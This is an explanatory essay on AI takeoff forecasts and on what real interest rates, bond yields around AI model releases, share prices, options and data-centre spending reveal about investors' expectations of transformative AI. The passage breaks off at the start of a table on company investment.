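No AI takeoff has happened, so forecasters have no record of predicting one. They do have records on smaller questions, where they have erred in both directions. FRI says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a good reason to doubt the panel's late dates. But a forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about the economy, where productivity growth has hardly changed.

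Davidson was also too cautious about investment. His model assumed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten already considered far too late in 2023. *AI 2027* overestimated coding uplift. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen.

A single forecaster's estimate can be unstable. Lifland's median forecast for AGI, which he equates with top-expert-dominating AI, moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. A year later, everyone on his team gave AGI at least a 35 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Sharp revisions are sensible when the evidence is surprising, but a forecast that can move so far in twelve months probably should have had a wide range from the start.

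AI systems may eventually provide a useful check on human forecasts of takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But many takeoff forecasts are conditional, such as how quickly output will grow if AGI arrives. In tests FRI ran about a year before that report, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

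Some current disagreements will be easier to settle. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then.

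## Why interest rates should reflect an expected takeoff

Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2027 would have little reason to save for 2056. By then AI would probably have either made people so rich that their savings hardly mattered or killed everyone. If enough people thought this way, they would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Real interest rates should therefore rise when people start to expect a takeoff, which could be long before it happens.

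Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online essay in January 2023, turned it into an academic paper that November, and revised the paper in June 2026. They prefer interest rates to share prices as a guide because expecting either a boom or extinction would push rates up. In the essay, they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

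Borrowers could push rates up too. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin says technology companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably raising rates already. He mentions a single Meta bond issue of about $27 billion.

### The formula

A saver who lends $100 gives up some spending today in return for more next year. The real interest rate has to make that worthwhile. In the standard theory, it is

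real rate = impatience + annual risk of death + γ × expected growth − ½γ² × growth variance

*Impatience* is the extra return people want just for waiting. The *annual risk of death* also raises interest rates, because lenders who might not be alive next year want more interest. The relevant risk here is that everyone dies, since people who expect only their own death may still save for their children.

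Growth in the formula means growth in consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1, people who expect to consume 3 per cent more next year want about 3 percentage points more interest, because next year's dollars will be worth about 3 per cent less to them.

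Chow and colleagues give an example with impatience at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and no uncertainty or risk of extinction. Growth of 1 per cent a year then produces a real rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent produces one of 31 per cent. Economists disagree about γ, and the paper mentions values from 0.5 to 5. Even at 0.5, growth of 30 per cent would mean a real rate of 16 per cent.

The last term is negative because people save more when they are unsure of the future. Suppose γ is 2 and a worker expects to spend $50,000 next year, but AI then makes it equally likely that she will spend $25,000 or $75,000. The average is the same, but compared with when she spends $50,000, an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to her in the bad case and a little under half as much in the good one. On average it would be worth 2.2 times as much, so she would save even at a much lower interest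 rate.

Variance is the square of the typical gap between growth and its average. With γ at 2, a typical gap of 2 percentage points lowers the real rate by only 0.08 points, but a gap of 10 points lowers it by 2 points. AI could raise both expected growth and uncertainty about growth, and Chow and colleagues accept that the real rate might then fall.

### What a possible takeoff does to a bond

The formula assumes that growth roughly follows a bell curve. A takeoff is more like a small chance of an enormous change, so it is easier to start with the price of a bond.

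A bond that pays $1,000 in today's purchasing power in thirty years, and nothing before then, costs $549 at a real yield of 2 per cent. Investors then decide there is a 20 per cent chance that a dollar will be worth almost nothing to its holder by that date, because everyone will be either dead or extremely rich. The payment now matters to them in only 80 per cent of possible futures, so they will pay only 80 per cent as much, or $439. At that price the bond yields 2.74 per cent.

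In general, if the probability is *q*, the yield rises by −ln(1 − *q*) divided by the years to maturity.

| Chance that a dollar is worth almost nothing by maturity | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.17 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Comparing yields on bonds of different maturities could show when investors expect a takeoff. If they saw a 20 per cent chance of one, all of it within the next ten years, the 10-year yield would rise by 2.2 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.74. If they saw the same total chance over thirty years, with equal risk each year, both yields would rise by 0.74 points.

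A dollar would still have some value in a boom. If people consumed ten times as much and γ was 1, an extra dollar would be worth a tenth as much to them. A 20 per cent chance of such a boom would then raise the 30-year yield by 0.66 percentage points, compared with 0.74 if a dollar became worthless.

A moderate chance of even a huge boom raises yields surprisingly little. With impatience of 1 per cent and γ of 1, as before, a 30-year bond would yield about 3 per cent if investors were certain that growth would stay at 2 per cent throughout, and about 11 per cent if they were certain that it would stay at 2 per cent for twenty years and then run at 30 per cent for ten. With a 20 per cent chance of the boom, the bond would yield only about 3.7 per cent, compared with the 4.6 per cent given by a weighted average of the two yields. This is because investors would still value the bond for the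 80 per cent chance that the boom doesn't happen, so a 20 per cent chance of a boom of any size can't reduce its price by more than a fifth.

Halperin said in March that the 30-year real rate was 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. That is almost exactly the yield in the first example. An analyst could read it as a normal rate of 2 per cent plus a 20 per cent chance of a takeoff, or as a normal rate of 2.75 per cent and no chance of one. To tell which is right, the analyst would have to know what the rate would be without AI.

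Economists don't know that to within a percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Their four estimates rose by between 0.96 and 1.47 points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. News about government borrowing explains about a fifth of the rise, and news about AI doesn't appear to explain any of it. They suggest that less open world trade, the cost of moving to clean energy or a higher premium for inflation risk might be responsible, but they call the rise a puzzle. A 5 per cent chance of a takeoff would add only 0.17 points to the yield on a 30-year bond, which would be impossible to pick out among changes of that size. Real rates have also kept moving since Halperin spoke. Haver Analytics' *Charts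 of the Week* reported in September 2026 that long-term bond yields had risen towards their highest levels in decades, mostly because of higher real rates.

Halperin claims only that yields rule out a confident expectation of about 30 per cent growth soon. He thinks interest rates would not clearly show whether investors expected 5 per cent. Shorter bonds are the better test of short timelines. An investor who saw a 50 per cent chance of a dollar becoming almost worthless within ten years would want nearly 7 percentage points more yield on a 10-year bond, which would be hard to miss. On a 30-year bond, the same belief would add only 2.3 points. That would leave less than half a point of the bond's March yield to cover all other factors, which is low but not absurd.

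### Whether growth really moves interest rates

Several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, list five of them and note that the studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of expected inflation, or both.

Chow and colleagues think those choices explain the results. Many studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, American inflation was 3.7 per cent, but professional forecasters expected 2.7 per cent for the year ahead. Using the first figure would make the one-year real rate look one percentage point too low. Short-term rates are also misleading because central banks raise them to fight inflation, which slows growth, so high rates coincide with low growth for a year or two. Chow and colleagues argue that expected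 growth drives rates over longer periods.

They therefore used long-term rates, taken from inflation-linked bonds where possible. Payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields are close to real rates. For other countries, they took ordinary 10-year yields and subtracted professional forecasts of inflation from a dataset covering 89 countries over about 30 years. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk that each government would default, based on the price of insurance against it. They then compared the resulting real rates with forecasts of growth over the next ten years from the same dataset.

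The November 2023 paper estimates how changes in real rates relate to changes in expected growth, over periods from a few months to five years. All twelve estimates were positive, and eleven were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by 0.2 to 1 point, averaging about half a point. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version also finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth.

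An effect of half a point corresponds to a γ of about 0.5, so growth of 30 per cent would still imply a real rate of around 16 per cent. But that is a huge extrapolation, because the authors excluded cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between one survey and the next, to limit the influence of outliers. They report that including those cases leaves the direction of the effect unchanged and most of the estimates significant. Expected growth also explains no more than a tenth of the variation in real rate changes, which is another reason to doubt that anyone could detect a small probability of takeoff in real rates.

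The paper also shows that high real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those periods overlap heavily and growth in the four countries tends to move together. Ageing populations also affect real rates. A test of cause and effect using announcements of new patents was still in progress in that version.

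Their evidence on the risk of death comes mostly from how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a diagnosis is hard to ignore, whereas most savers have probably never estimated the risk of extinction from AI.

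### Betting against a mistaken market

If bond investors are wrong about takeoff, someone who knows better should be able to profit, and their trades should move yields towards the right level. The obvious trade is to sell long-term bonds short. In the example above, a trader could borrow the bond, sell it for $549, and buy it back for $439 once other investors also saw a 20 per cent chance of takeoff. The trader would make $110 while money was still useful.

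The trade works only if other investors change their minds before the takeoff. Otherwise, the trader will be dead or will collect the profit when everyone is already rich. Waiting is also risky, because if the yield fell by one point for an unrelated reason, the bond's price would rise to $741 and the lender might demand more collateral than the trader could find.

Someone who expected a takeoff could instead borrow money and spend it now, whether or not anyone else agreed. But a person who sees a 20 per cent chance of takeoff still sees an 80 per cent chance of having to repay the loan, and few people can borrow for thirty years at anything like the government's rate. A well-informed minority would also have little effect on prices. If investors with a tenth of all wealth put the chance of takeoff at 20 per cent and the rest put it at zero, the wealth-weighted average would be 2 per cent,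 and the 30-year yield would rise by only about 0.07 percentage points.

The paper's main reply is that financial markets are good at combining what many people know, and that ordinary savers need not foresee a takeoff as long as financial markets price it in. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin also says that share prices depend on payments 10 or 20 years away, so investors have to think about the distant future. He gives the example of a February 2026 essay, written as a memo from 2028, that described AI destroying white-collar jobs and consumer demand. Share prices fell after it spread online. If the essay caused the fall, though, the example is also evidence that investors had not already thought the matter through, because a work of fiction should not move prices if they had.

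The reply is stronger for a slow takeoff than for a fast one. In a slow takeoff, several years of unusual growth would persuade other investors while the world still worked more or less normally, so a trader who had sold bonds early could expect to be paid in time. If AI went from unimpressive to overwhelming within months, there might be no such period. Low yields are therefore stronger evidence against a slow takeoff happening soon than against a fast one happening soon.

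### Who gets richer

The formula uses one growth rate for everyone and assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". AI might, for example, invent goods so desirable that an extra dollar stays as valuable as ever. Someone who expects AI to develop a treatment that adds twenty healthy years might save hard to afford it. Chow and colleagues accept that real rates need not rise in that case. Rates also need not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's and AI makes everyone richer together. The risk of extinction would still push rates up in both cases.

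The effect on yields also depends on whether bondholders share in the boom. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI makes the world much richer but leaves bondholders consuming a fifth less than they otherwise would, because they lose their salaries and own few shares. If γ is 2, an extra dollar in that scenario would be worth 1.56 times as much to them. They would therefore pay about 11 per cent more for the 30-year bond, and its yield would fall by 0.36 percentage points.

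The economist Caleb Maresca reaches a similar result with a full model, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion with a different model. It assumes that the wealthier a household is when transformative AI arrives, the more AI labour it will control. Households therefore compete for wealth, which raises interest rates substantially before the AI exists.

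Chow and colleagues consider models in which savers cannot insure against risks to their own incomes. If those risks are unrelated to economic growth, real rates are lower than they would otherwise be but rise just as much with each extra point of growth. Rates still rise with growth if savers' incomes go up and down with the economy. These results do not cover Maresca's 2026 model, in which AI raises output but can leave bondholders worse off.

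## How bond markets have responded to AI news

If investors reason as Chow and colleagues expect, evidence of faster AI progress should raise long-term yields. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 dates when leading laboratories released new models, and found that yields fell. The July 2026 version of their paper supersedes their 2025 study, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024.

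### Thirty release dates

The dates run from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and sixteen fall in 2025. They cover major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four labs that most often had a model near the top of Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes.

Andrews and Farboodi measure the change in yields from 15 trading days (three weeks) before each release to 15 trading days after it, then repeat the measurement with 30 trading days on each side. A wide window includes reactions to news that leaks early or that investors take time to digest, but it also includes reactions to more news unrelated to AI.

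The windows around model releases overlap. For example, 20 November 2025 was six trading days after GPT-5.1, three after Grok 4.1, two after Gemini 3 Pro and fourteen before GPT-5.2. A regression therefore treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. This assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

The paper uses the Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" to separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them. The median date moved earlier around 17 of the releases, which count as good news for AI progress, and later around the other 13.

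On average across all the releases, yields at some long maturities fell by more than 10 basis points and stayed lower for about six weeks. On a thirty-year bond that pays nothing before it matures, a fall of 10 basis points raises the price by about 3 per cent. Yields on inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the declines. The declines came mainly around the 17 good-news releases.

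The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outsiders sometimes see models early, and METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But a lead as long as two or three weeks leaves more room for an unrelated cause.

### Whether it could be chance

Yields often move by 10 basis points for ordinary reasons, so a fall across 30 dates could be due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi test for this in two main ways.

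The permutation test repeats the calculation 5,000 times, each time using 30 randomly chosen trading days, with the same number in each year as the real releases. If few of the random sets produce a change as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that laboratories choose release dates more or less at random within a year, which would be wrong if one company's release prompts another's.

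The time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the real release dates and slides the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, which preserves the bunching of the releases. It assumes instead that yields behave broadly the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

Each test produces a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Because the paper examines bonds of many maturities, one could show an extreme result by chance, so the figures below include a correction for this.

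| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 good-news dates | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad-news dates | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all the releases together, the evidence is suggestive at best. The correction doesn't allow for having tried two windows, so a cautious reader would double the smaller p-value for each test, giving 0.078 and 0.16. The evidence is stronger for the good-news releases, at 0.014 and 0.06. Over the 15-day window, yields also fell more when the forecast moved further towards an early date (a correlation of 0.59 for 20-year bonds), but this relationship almost disappears over 30 days.

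The good-news result holds up in most of the paper's other checks. It changes little when any single date is removed, including 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It also holds for longer maturities after Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. Removing certain sets of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant, though the direction stays the same.

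### What the fall would mean in theory

Andrews and Farboodi infer changes in beliefs from the real rates that bond prices imply for years more than a decade ahead. Those rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. In the formula from the previous section, the real rate includes γ times expected growth. If γ is 2, the fall could mean that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 points. It could also mean that the average release lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome that makes savings irrelevant, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points, or that some mixture of the two occurred.

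Either reading is odd because the fall came mainly when forecasters thought AI was arriving sooner, and faster progress should make a boom or a catastrophe more likely.

The totals over 30 releases are also odd. They amount to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, or of 2.93 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. The probability could fall that far only if investors in 2022 had put it at 2.93 per cent a year or more, which compounds to at least 59 per cent over 30 years. Hardly anyone in finance was discussing odds that high at the time.

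Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds helps a little. If everyone is dead or unimaginably rich on the day two such bonds mature, both are worthless, so a change in only the probability of that outcome would move both prices by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities, so something else must have changed, perhaps expected inflation.

### Other explanations for lower yields

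The simplest alternative explanation is *greater uncertainty*, since people who are less sure of the future save more, which lowers interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of it. Small differences in the growth rate compound, so uncertainty about long-run growth should lower the rate for year 20 more than the rate for year 11. They observe about the same fall in both. However, their test relies on strong assumptions, including that beliefs about growth follow a bell curve. The investment firm PIMCO attributes around half of the fall to a lower *term premium*, the extra yield investors want for tying up money for years instead of lending it repeatedly for short periods. It thinks precautionary saving is part of the reason.

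Yields may fall because the gains from AI go to other people. In Maresca's 2026 model, AI makes owners of risky assets richer but can leave bondholders worse off. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduces, the extra return on shares over safe loans rises from 6 per cent to more than 20 per cent a year. Yields fall in the model, as they did in the market, but the effect is "muted" at every maturity, which fits a single fall of 10 basis points better than thirty such falls. In Maresca's 2025 model, by contrast, households' competition for AI labour raised one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it.

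*A glut of savings* could lower yields if AI enriches people who save most of what they gain. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models this with owners of capital who enjoy being wealthy as well as spending. In the long run, the interest rate in the model is

impatience / (1 + θ × owners' wealth)

where θ (theta) measures how much they enjoy wealth for its own sake. Suppose impatience is 4 per cent and θ times wealth is 1, so the rate is 2 per cent. If their wealth doubles, it falls to 1.3 per cent.

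In Caballero's model, the economy reaches low interest rates only if the boom lasts long enough. During the boom, optimistic investors push up the price of AI companies, the companies build more, and their demand for funds raises the interest rate. If investors lose their optimism before enough has been built, the economy goes back to where it began. The model therefore suggests that good AI news should raise short-term real yields, even if very long-term ones fall. But around the good-news releases, inflation-linked yields fell most at short maturities, which doesn't fit the model.

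*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) proposes safer government finances as the explanation. Tax revenue grows with the economy, while much public spending does not. According to official rules of thumb cited in the paper, if American productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so owners of government debt are in effect betting on growth.

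They calculate that 0.1 points of extra annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the roughly $32 trillion debt. Yields would fall by about 70 basis points, even after allowing for the usual rise in real rates when growth increases. A fall of 10 basis points therefore requires investors to expect only about 0.014 points more growth a year, which is far more plausible than a large fall in expected growth.

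The evidence that yields fell because investors thought the government had become safer is mixed. Insurance against an American default should then have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year cover, although five-year yields fell. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell as well. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields might have widened around good news, but it did not. Kung and colleagues' valuation of the debt is also positive only because they assume surpluses after 2055. They put the value of the next thirty years of budget balances, before interest, at minus $12.5 trillion. Congress might also spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

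None of the four explains why good news lowers yields while bad news does not raise them. In Kung and colleagues' model, one percentage point more growth raises the value of the debt by 108 per cent and one point less lowers it by 87 per cent, so yields should rise almost as much on bad news as they fall on good. Uncertainty could rise after any surprise, but then yields should fall around both kinds of release.

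Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast date for general AI were closer to neutral than bad news, if investors also cared about another Metaculus question. That question asked whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, and the probability still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. This explanation is plausible but thinly supported. The probability didn't change around nine of the 13, mostly because it was already above 95 per cent by late 2023.

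### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that study are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeats the study with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models, adding releases from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. The table shows the change in basis points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after.

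| 30-year bond | Closed models | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-linked | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

When open and closed releases are combined, the effect is close to zero. That would remove the puzzle of the enormous totals, since the open releases would have cancelled most of the effect of the closed ones. The gap between the two groups is the firmest result. The evidence for a rise around open releases is weaker, with *p*-values of 0.04 to 0.08 for ordinary bonds, and in some robustness checks the rise is indistinguishable from the general trend.

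Björkegren finds that neither capability nor Chinese origin explains the gap, although open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones and many are Chinese. Splitting the releases by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later doesn't explain it either. This doesn't fit easily with Andrews and Farboodi's main finding, although the two studies use different releases and periods. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less significant.

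The contrast fits Maresca's explanation better than the fiscal one. A closed model's profits go mainly to its owner, while cheap open models could spread the gains to people who hold bonds. The government could tax growth from either kind. Björkegren also suggests that open models lead more companies to invest in their own AI systems, which would raise demand for loans. But the sample is small, and laboratories may time open and closed releases differently for reasons that also affect bonds.

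### Real yields in 2026

Yields can fall around AI releases and still rise over the year, and they rose a long way in 2026. The 30-year inflation-linked yield went from −0.6 per cent at the end of 2021 to a close of 2.87 per cent on 17 July 2026. That was the highest since the government reintroduced these bonds in 2010, according to Richter (2026), *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*.

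The rise continued in the autumn. Auctions of a ten-year inflation-linked US bond produced real yields of 2.44 per cent in July, 2.65 in September and 2.90 on 19 November, the highest since 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), from the German finance site Aktiencheck. On 23 November, real yields were 2.58 per cent for five years, 2.78 for ten and 3.19 for thirty, according to the same site's *US-Anleihen* (2026). The ten-year figure had risen by about one percentage point in a year. By 2 December, the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds was about 5.06 per cent (*Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen*, 2026). If investors still expected inflation of about 2.15 per cent, as at the November auction, the real yield was about 2.9 per cent.

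Some analysts think AI is partly responsible. A Reuters story from June, republished by the Philippine bank Metrobank as *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*, attributes part of May's sell-off to AI investment. That sell-off took the ordinary 30-year yield to its highest since 2007. But AI investment can raise yields without investors expecting a takeoff. When companies borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, they raise interest rates now, as a boom in railways or housing would, whether or not the data centres ever transform the economy.

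Borrowing for AI can raise government yields because AI companies and governments compete for the same savings. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) says data centres are likely to create a large amount of long-term debt. Fortune (2026) reports that highly rated American companies issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds from January to July, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. The market strategist Ed Yardeni noted that AI companies still paid little more than the government to borrow, and concluded that the pressure had shown up in government yields. MSCI replies in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* that many AI companies' bonds have since begun to yield more relative to government bonds. They are therefore becoming less of a substitute for them, although the amount of debt could still raise all yields.

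Causes other than AI probably contributed more to the rise in yields. The ordinary ten-year yield was below 4 per cent in late February, when the United States went to war with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. It peaked at 5.36 per cent on 7 October, according to Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026). The article also mentions stubborn inflation, expected Federal Reserve rate rises and the budget deficit. The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* puts that deficit at almost $2 trillion a year.

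In the first part of the rise, between 27 February and 27 May, the ten-year yield gained 51 basis points. PIMCO (2026) attributed 38 of these to higher expected short-term rates and 13 to the term premium. Heavy issuance of long-term AI debt should mainly raise the term premium, so it probably accounted for only a small part of the increase by then. AI spending might also have contributed to the 38 points by overheating the economy and forcing the Federal Reserve to respond.

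Government borrowing costs also rose in most other G7 countries, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). That makes a purely American cause less likely, but it is consistent with an expected takeoff, which would affect savers everywhere.

Comparing bonds of different maturities is a better test. Between July and 23 November, the ten-year real yield rose by about 0.34 percentage points and the 30-year by about 0.32. If investors had simply become more convinced of a takeoff within ten years, the 30-year yield should have risen only about a third as much as the ten-year. The roughly equal rises could mean that investors saw an extra 9 per cent chance of a takeoff, spread evenly over thirty years, but they could also come from heavier borrowing or a lasting rise in expected interest rates.

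November's yields also show how hard it is to link a market move to one piece of news. METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November, and the AI Futures team brought its forecasts forward on the 10th. Early in the month, a sell-off in technology shares sent investors into government bonds, and yields fell. The ten-year real yield then jumped from 2.66 per cent on 9 November to 2.91 per cent on the 13th, according to an earlier *US-Anleihen* article. Either move could be read as a reaction to AI news, but the jump more likely happened because October's inflation was higher than expected, which made traders expect more rate rises.

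Under Chow and colleagues' theory, the five-year yield of 2.58 per cent limits how likely bond investors can think it is that a dollar will be worth almost nothing within five years. If the whole yield were compensation for that risk, the chance would be about 12 per cent. The actual chance should be lower, because ordinary impatience and growth presumably account for some of the yield. The limit would not hold if bondholders expected AI to leave them poorer, as in Maresca's 2026 model.

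## What stock prices and company spending reveal

A bond pays a fixed sum, so its price mostly reflects how much investors value money at different dates. A share price also depends on how much profit AI will bring and how much of it current shareholders will keep after competitors, customers, workers and governments take their part. For this reason, Halperin calls shares "a giant pain in the butt" (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

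Faster economic growth from AI could raise a company's share price, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much dividend growth and the return investors require each rise. If dividends grow at a steady rate forever, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate. With a dividend of $5, a required return of 7 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, the share is worth $100. Suppose AI then raises economic growth by 3 percentage points. If dividends also grow 3 points faster and nothing else changes, the share is worth $250. If the required return rises by 3 points too, as Halperin's rule of thumb suggests, the share is still worth $100. If the required return rises by 3 points but competition limits the extra dividend growth to 1 point, the share falls to $71.

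### AI shares as insurance

Investors may also buy AI shares because they fear that a sudden advance might take their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models these purchases as partial insurance.

Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, explains in a preface he wrote himself that AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 produced the model, proofs and prose of the paper's main text. He supplied an outline and a set of tests, and corrected a handful of errors by hand. He warns that one proposition, about when people would rather stop AI altogether, is wrong as written. The error does not affect the share prices, and the figures for non-AI shares are easy to reproduce from the paper's formula.

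In the July 2026 version, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by half. Most of the gain goes to people who own AI companies privately, such as founders and early backers. The typical investor's share of consumption halves, so she consumes a quarter less. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is then worth 3.2 times as much to her. Dividends from listed AI companies then also rise 3.2-fold, while those from other companies rise only 1.2-fold.

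| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1 per cent annual chance, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. Extinction risk shrinks this premium because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance the shares provide. The premium would also shrink if investors expected the government to tax AI's owners and compensate everyone else, or if they could buy stakes in the private AI companies. Anthropic's listing let them buy one such stake, so on this theory it should have made other AI shares slightly less appealing.

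Chen's evidence that actual prices contain such a premium is thin. He notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50 per cent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but accepts that part of the difference comes from faster growth in earnings.

Even so, the insurance motive could badly mislead anyone who tries to read probabilities from share prices. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a takeoff in which displaced investors consume half as much as before. If γ is 3, a dollar is then worth eight times as much to them. An AI share pays $10 after a takeoff and its normal $1 otherwise. Weighting each payoff by what a dollar is worth at the time gives

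0.01 × 8 × $10 + 0.99 × 1 × $1 = $1.79.

By the same calculation, a safe asset that pays $1 whether or not takeoff happens is worth $1.07. The share therefore costs 1.67 times as much as a safe claim to its normal payoff. An analyst who ignores the insurance motive would solve 10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.67 and conclude that investors see a 7.5 per cent chance of takeoff.

If investors expect a takeoff to make them rich, prices instead understate the chance they assign to it, as in the earlier example where a belief in a 10 per cent chance looked like 3.3 per cent.

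### What options could add

Option prices show how widely investors think a share price might vary. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100, a one-year option to buy it at $300 costs 50 cents, and one to buy it at $310 costs 40 cents. An investor who buys the first and sells the second spends 10 cents and receives $10 if the share ends the year above $310. If we ignore a year's interest, that price implies a 1 per cent chance that the share will more than triple.

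Option prices could help show whether Anthropic's $1.3 trillion price reflects near-certain profits or a one in ten chance of profits worth $13 trillion. In the first case, an option to buy the whole company for $6.5 trillion would be almost worthless. In the second, it would have a one in ten chance of paying $6.5 trillion, so it would be worth about $650 billion, half as much as the company. Prices of options on a broad share index could then help show whether investors expected a boom across the economy or just one very successful company.

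However, most exchange-traded options expire within two or three years, and few people trade those with very high strike prices. Option prices are also subject to the insurance problem. If displaced investors would value a dollar eight times as much after takeoff, an option-implied chance of 1 per cent means a true chance of about 0.13 per cent. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) mentions option-implied prices among the theoretical foundations for diagnosing bubbles, but it is unclear whether anyone has used them to publish an estimate of the chance of takeoff.

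### What company spending implies

Managers also bet on AI when they build data centres. Sarma and colleagues consider this spending informative because the people betting can lose money. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how productive AI would have to be to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
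|---|---|---|---|---|---|
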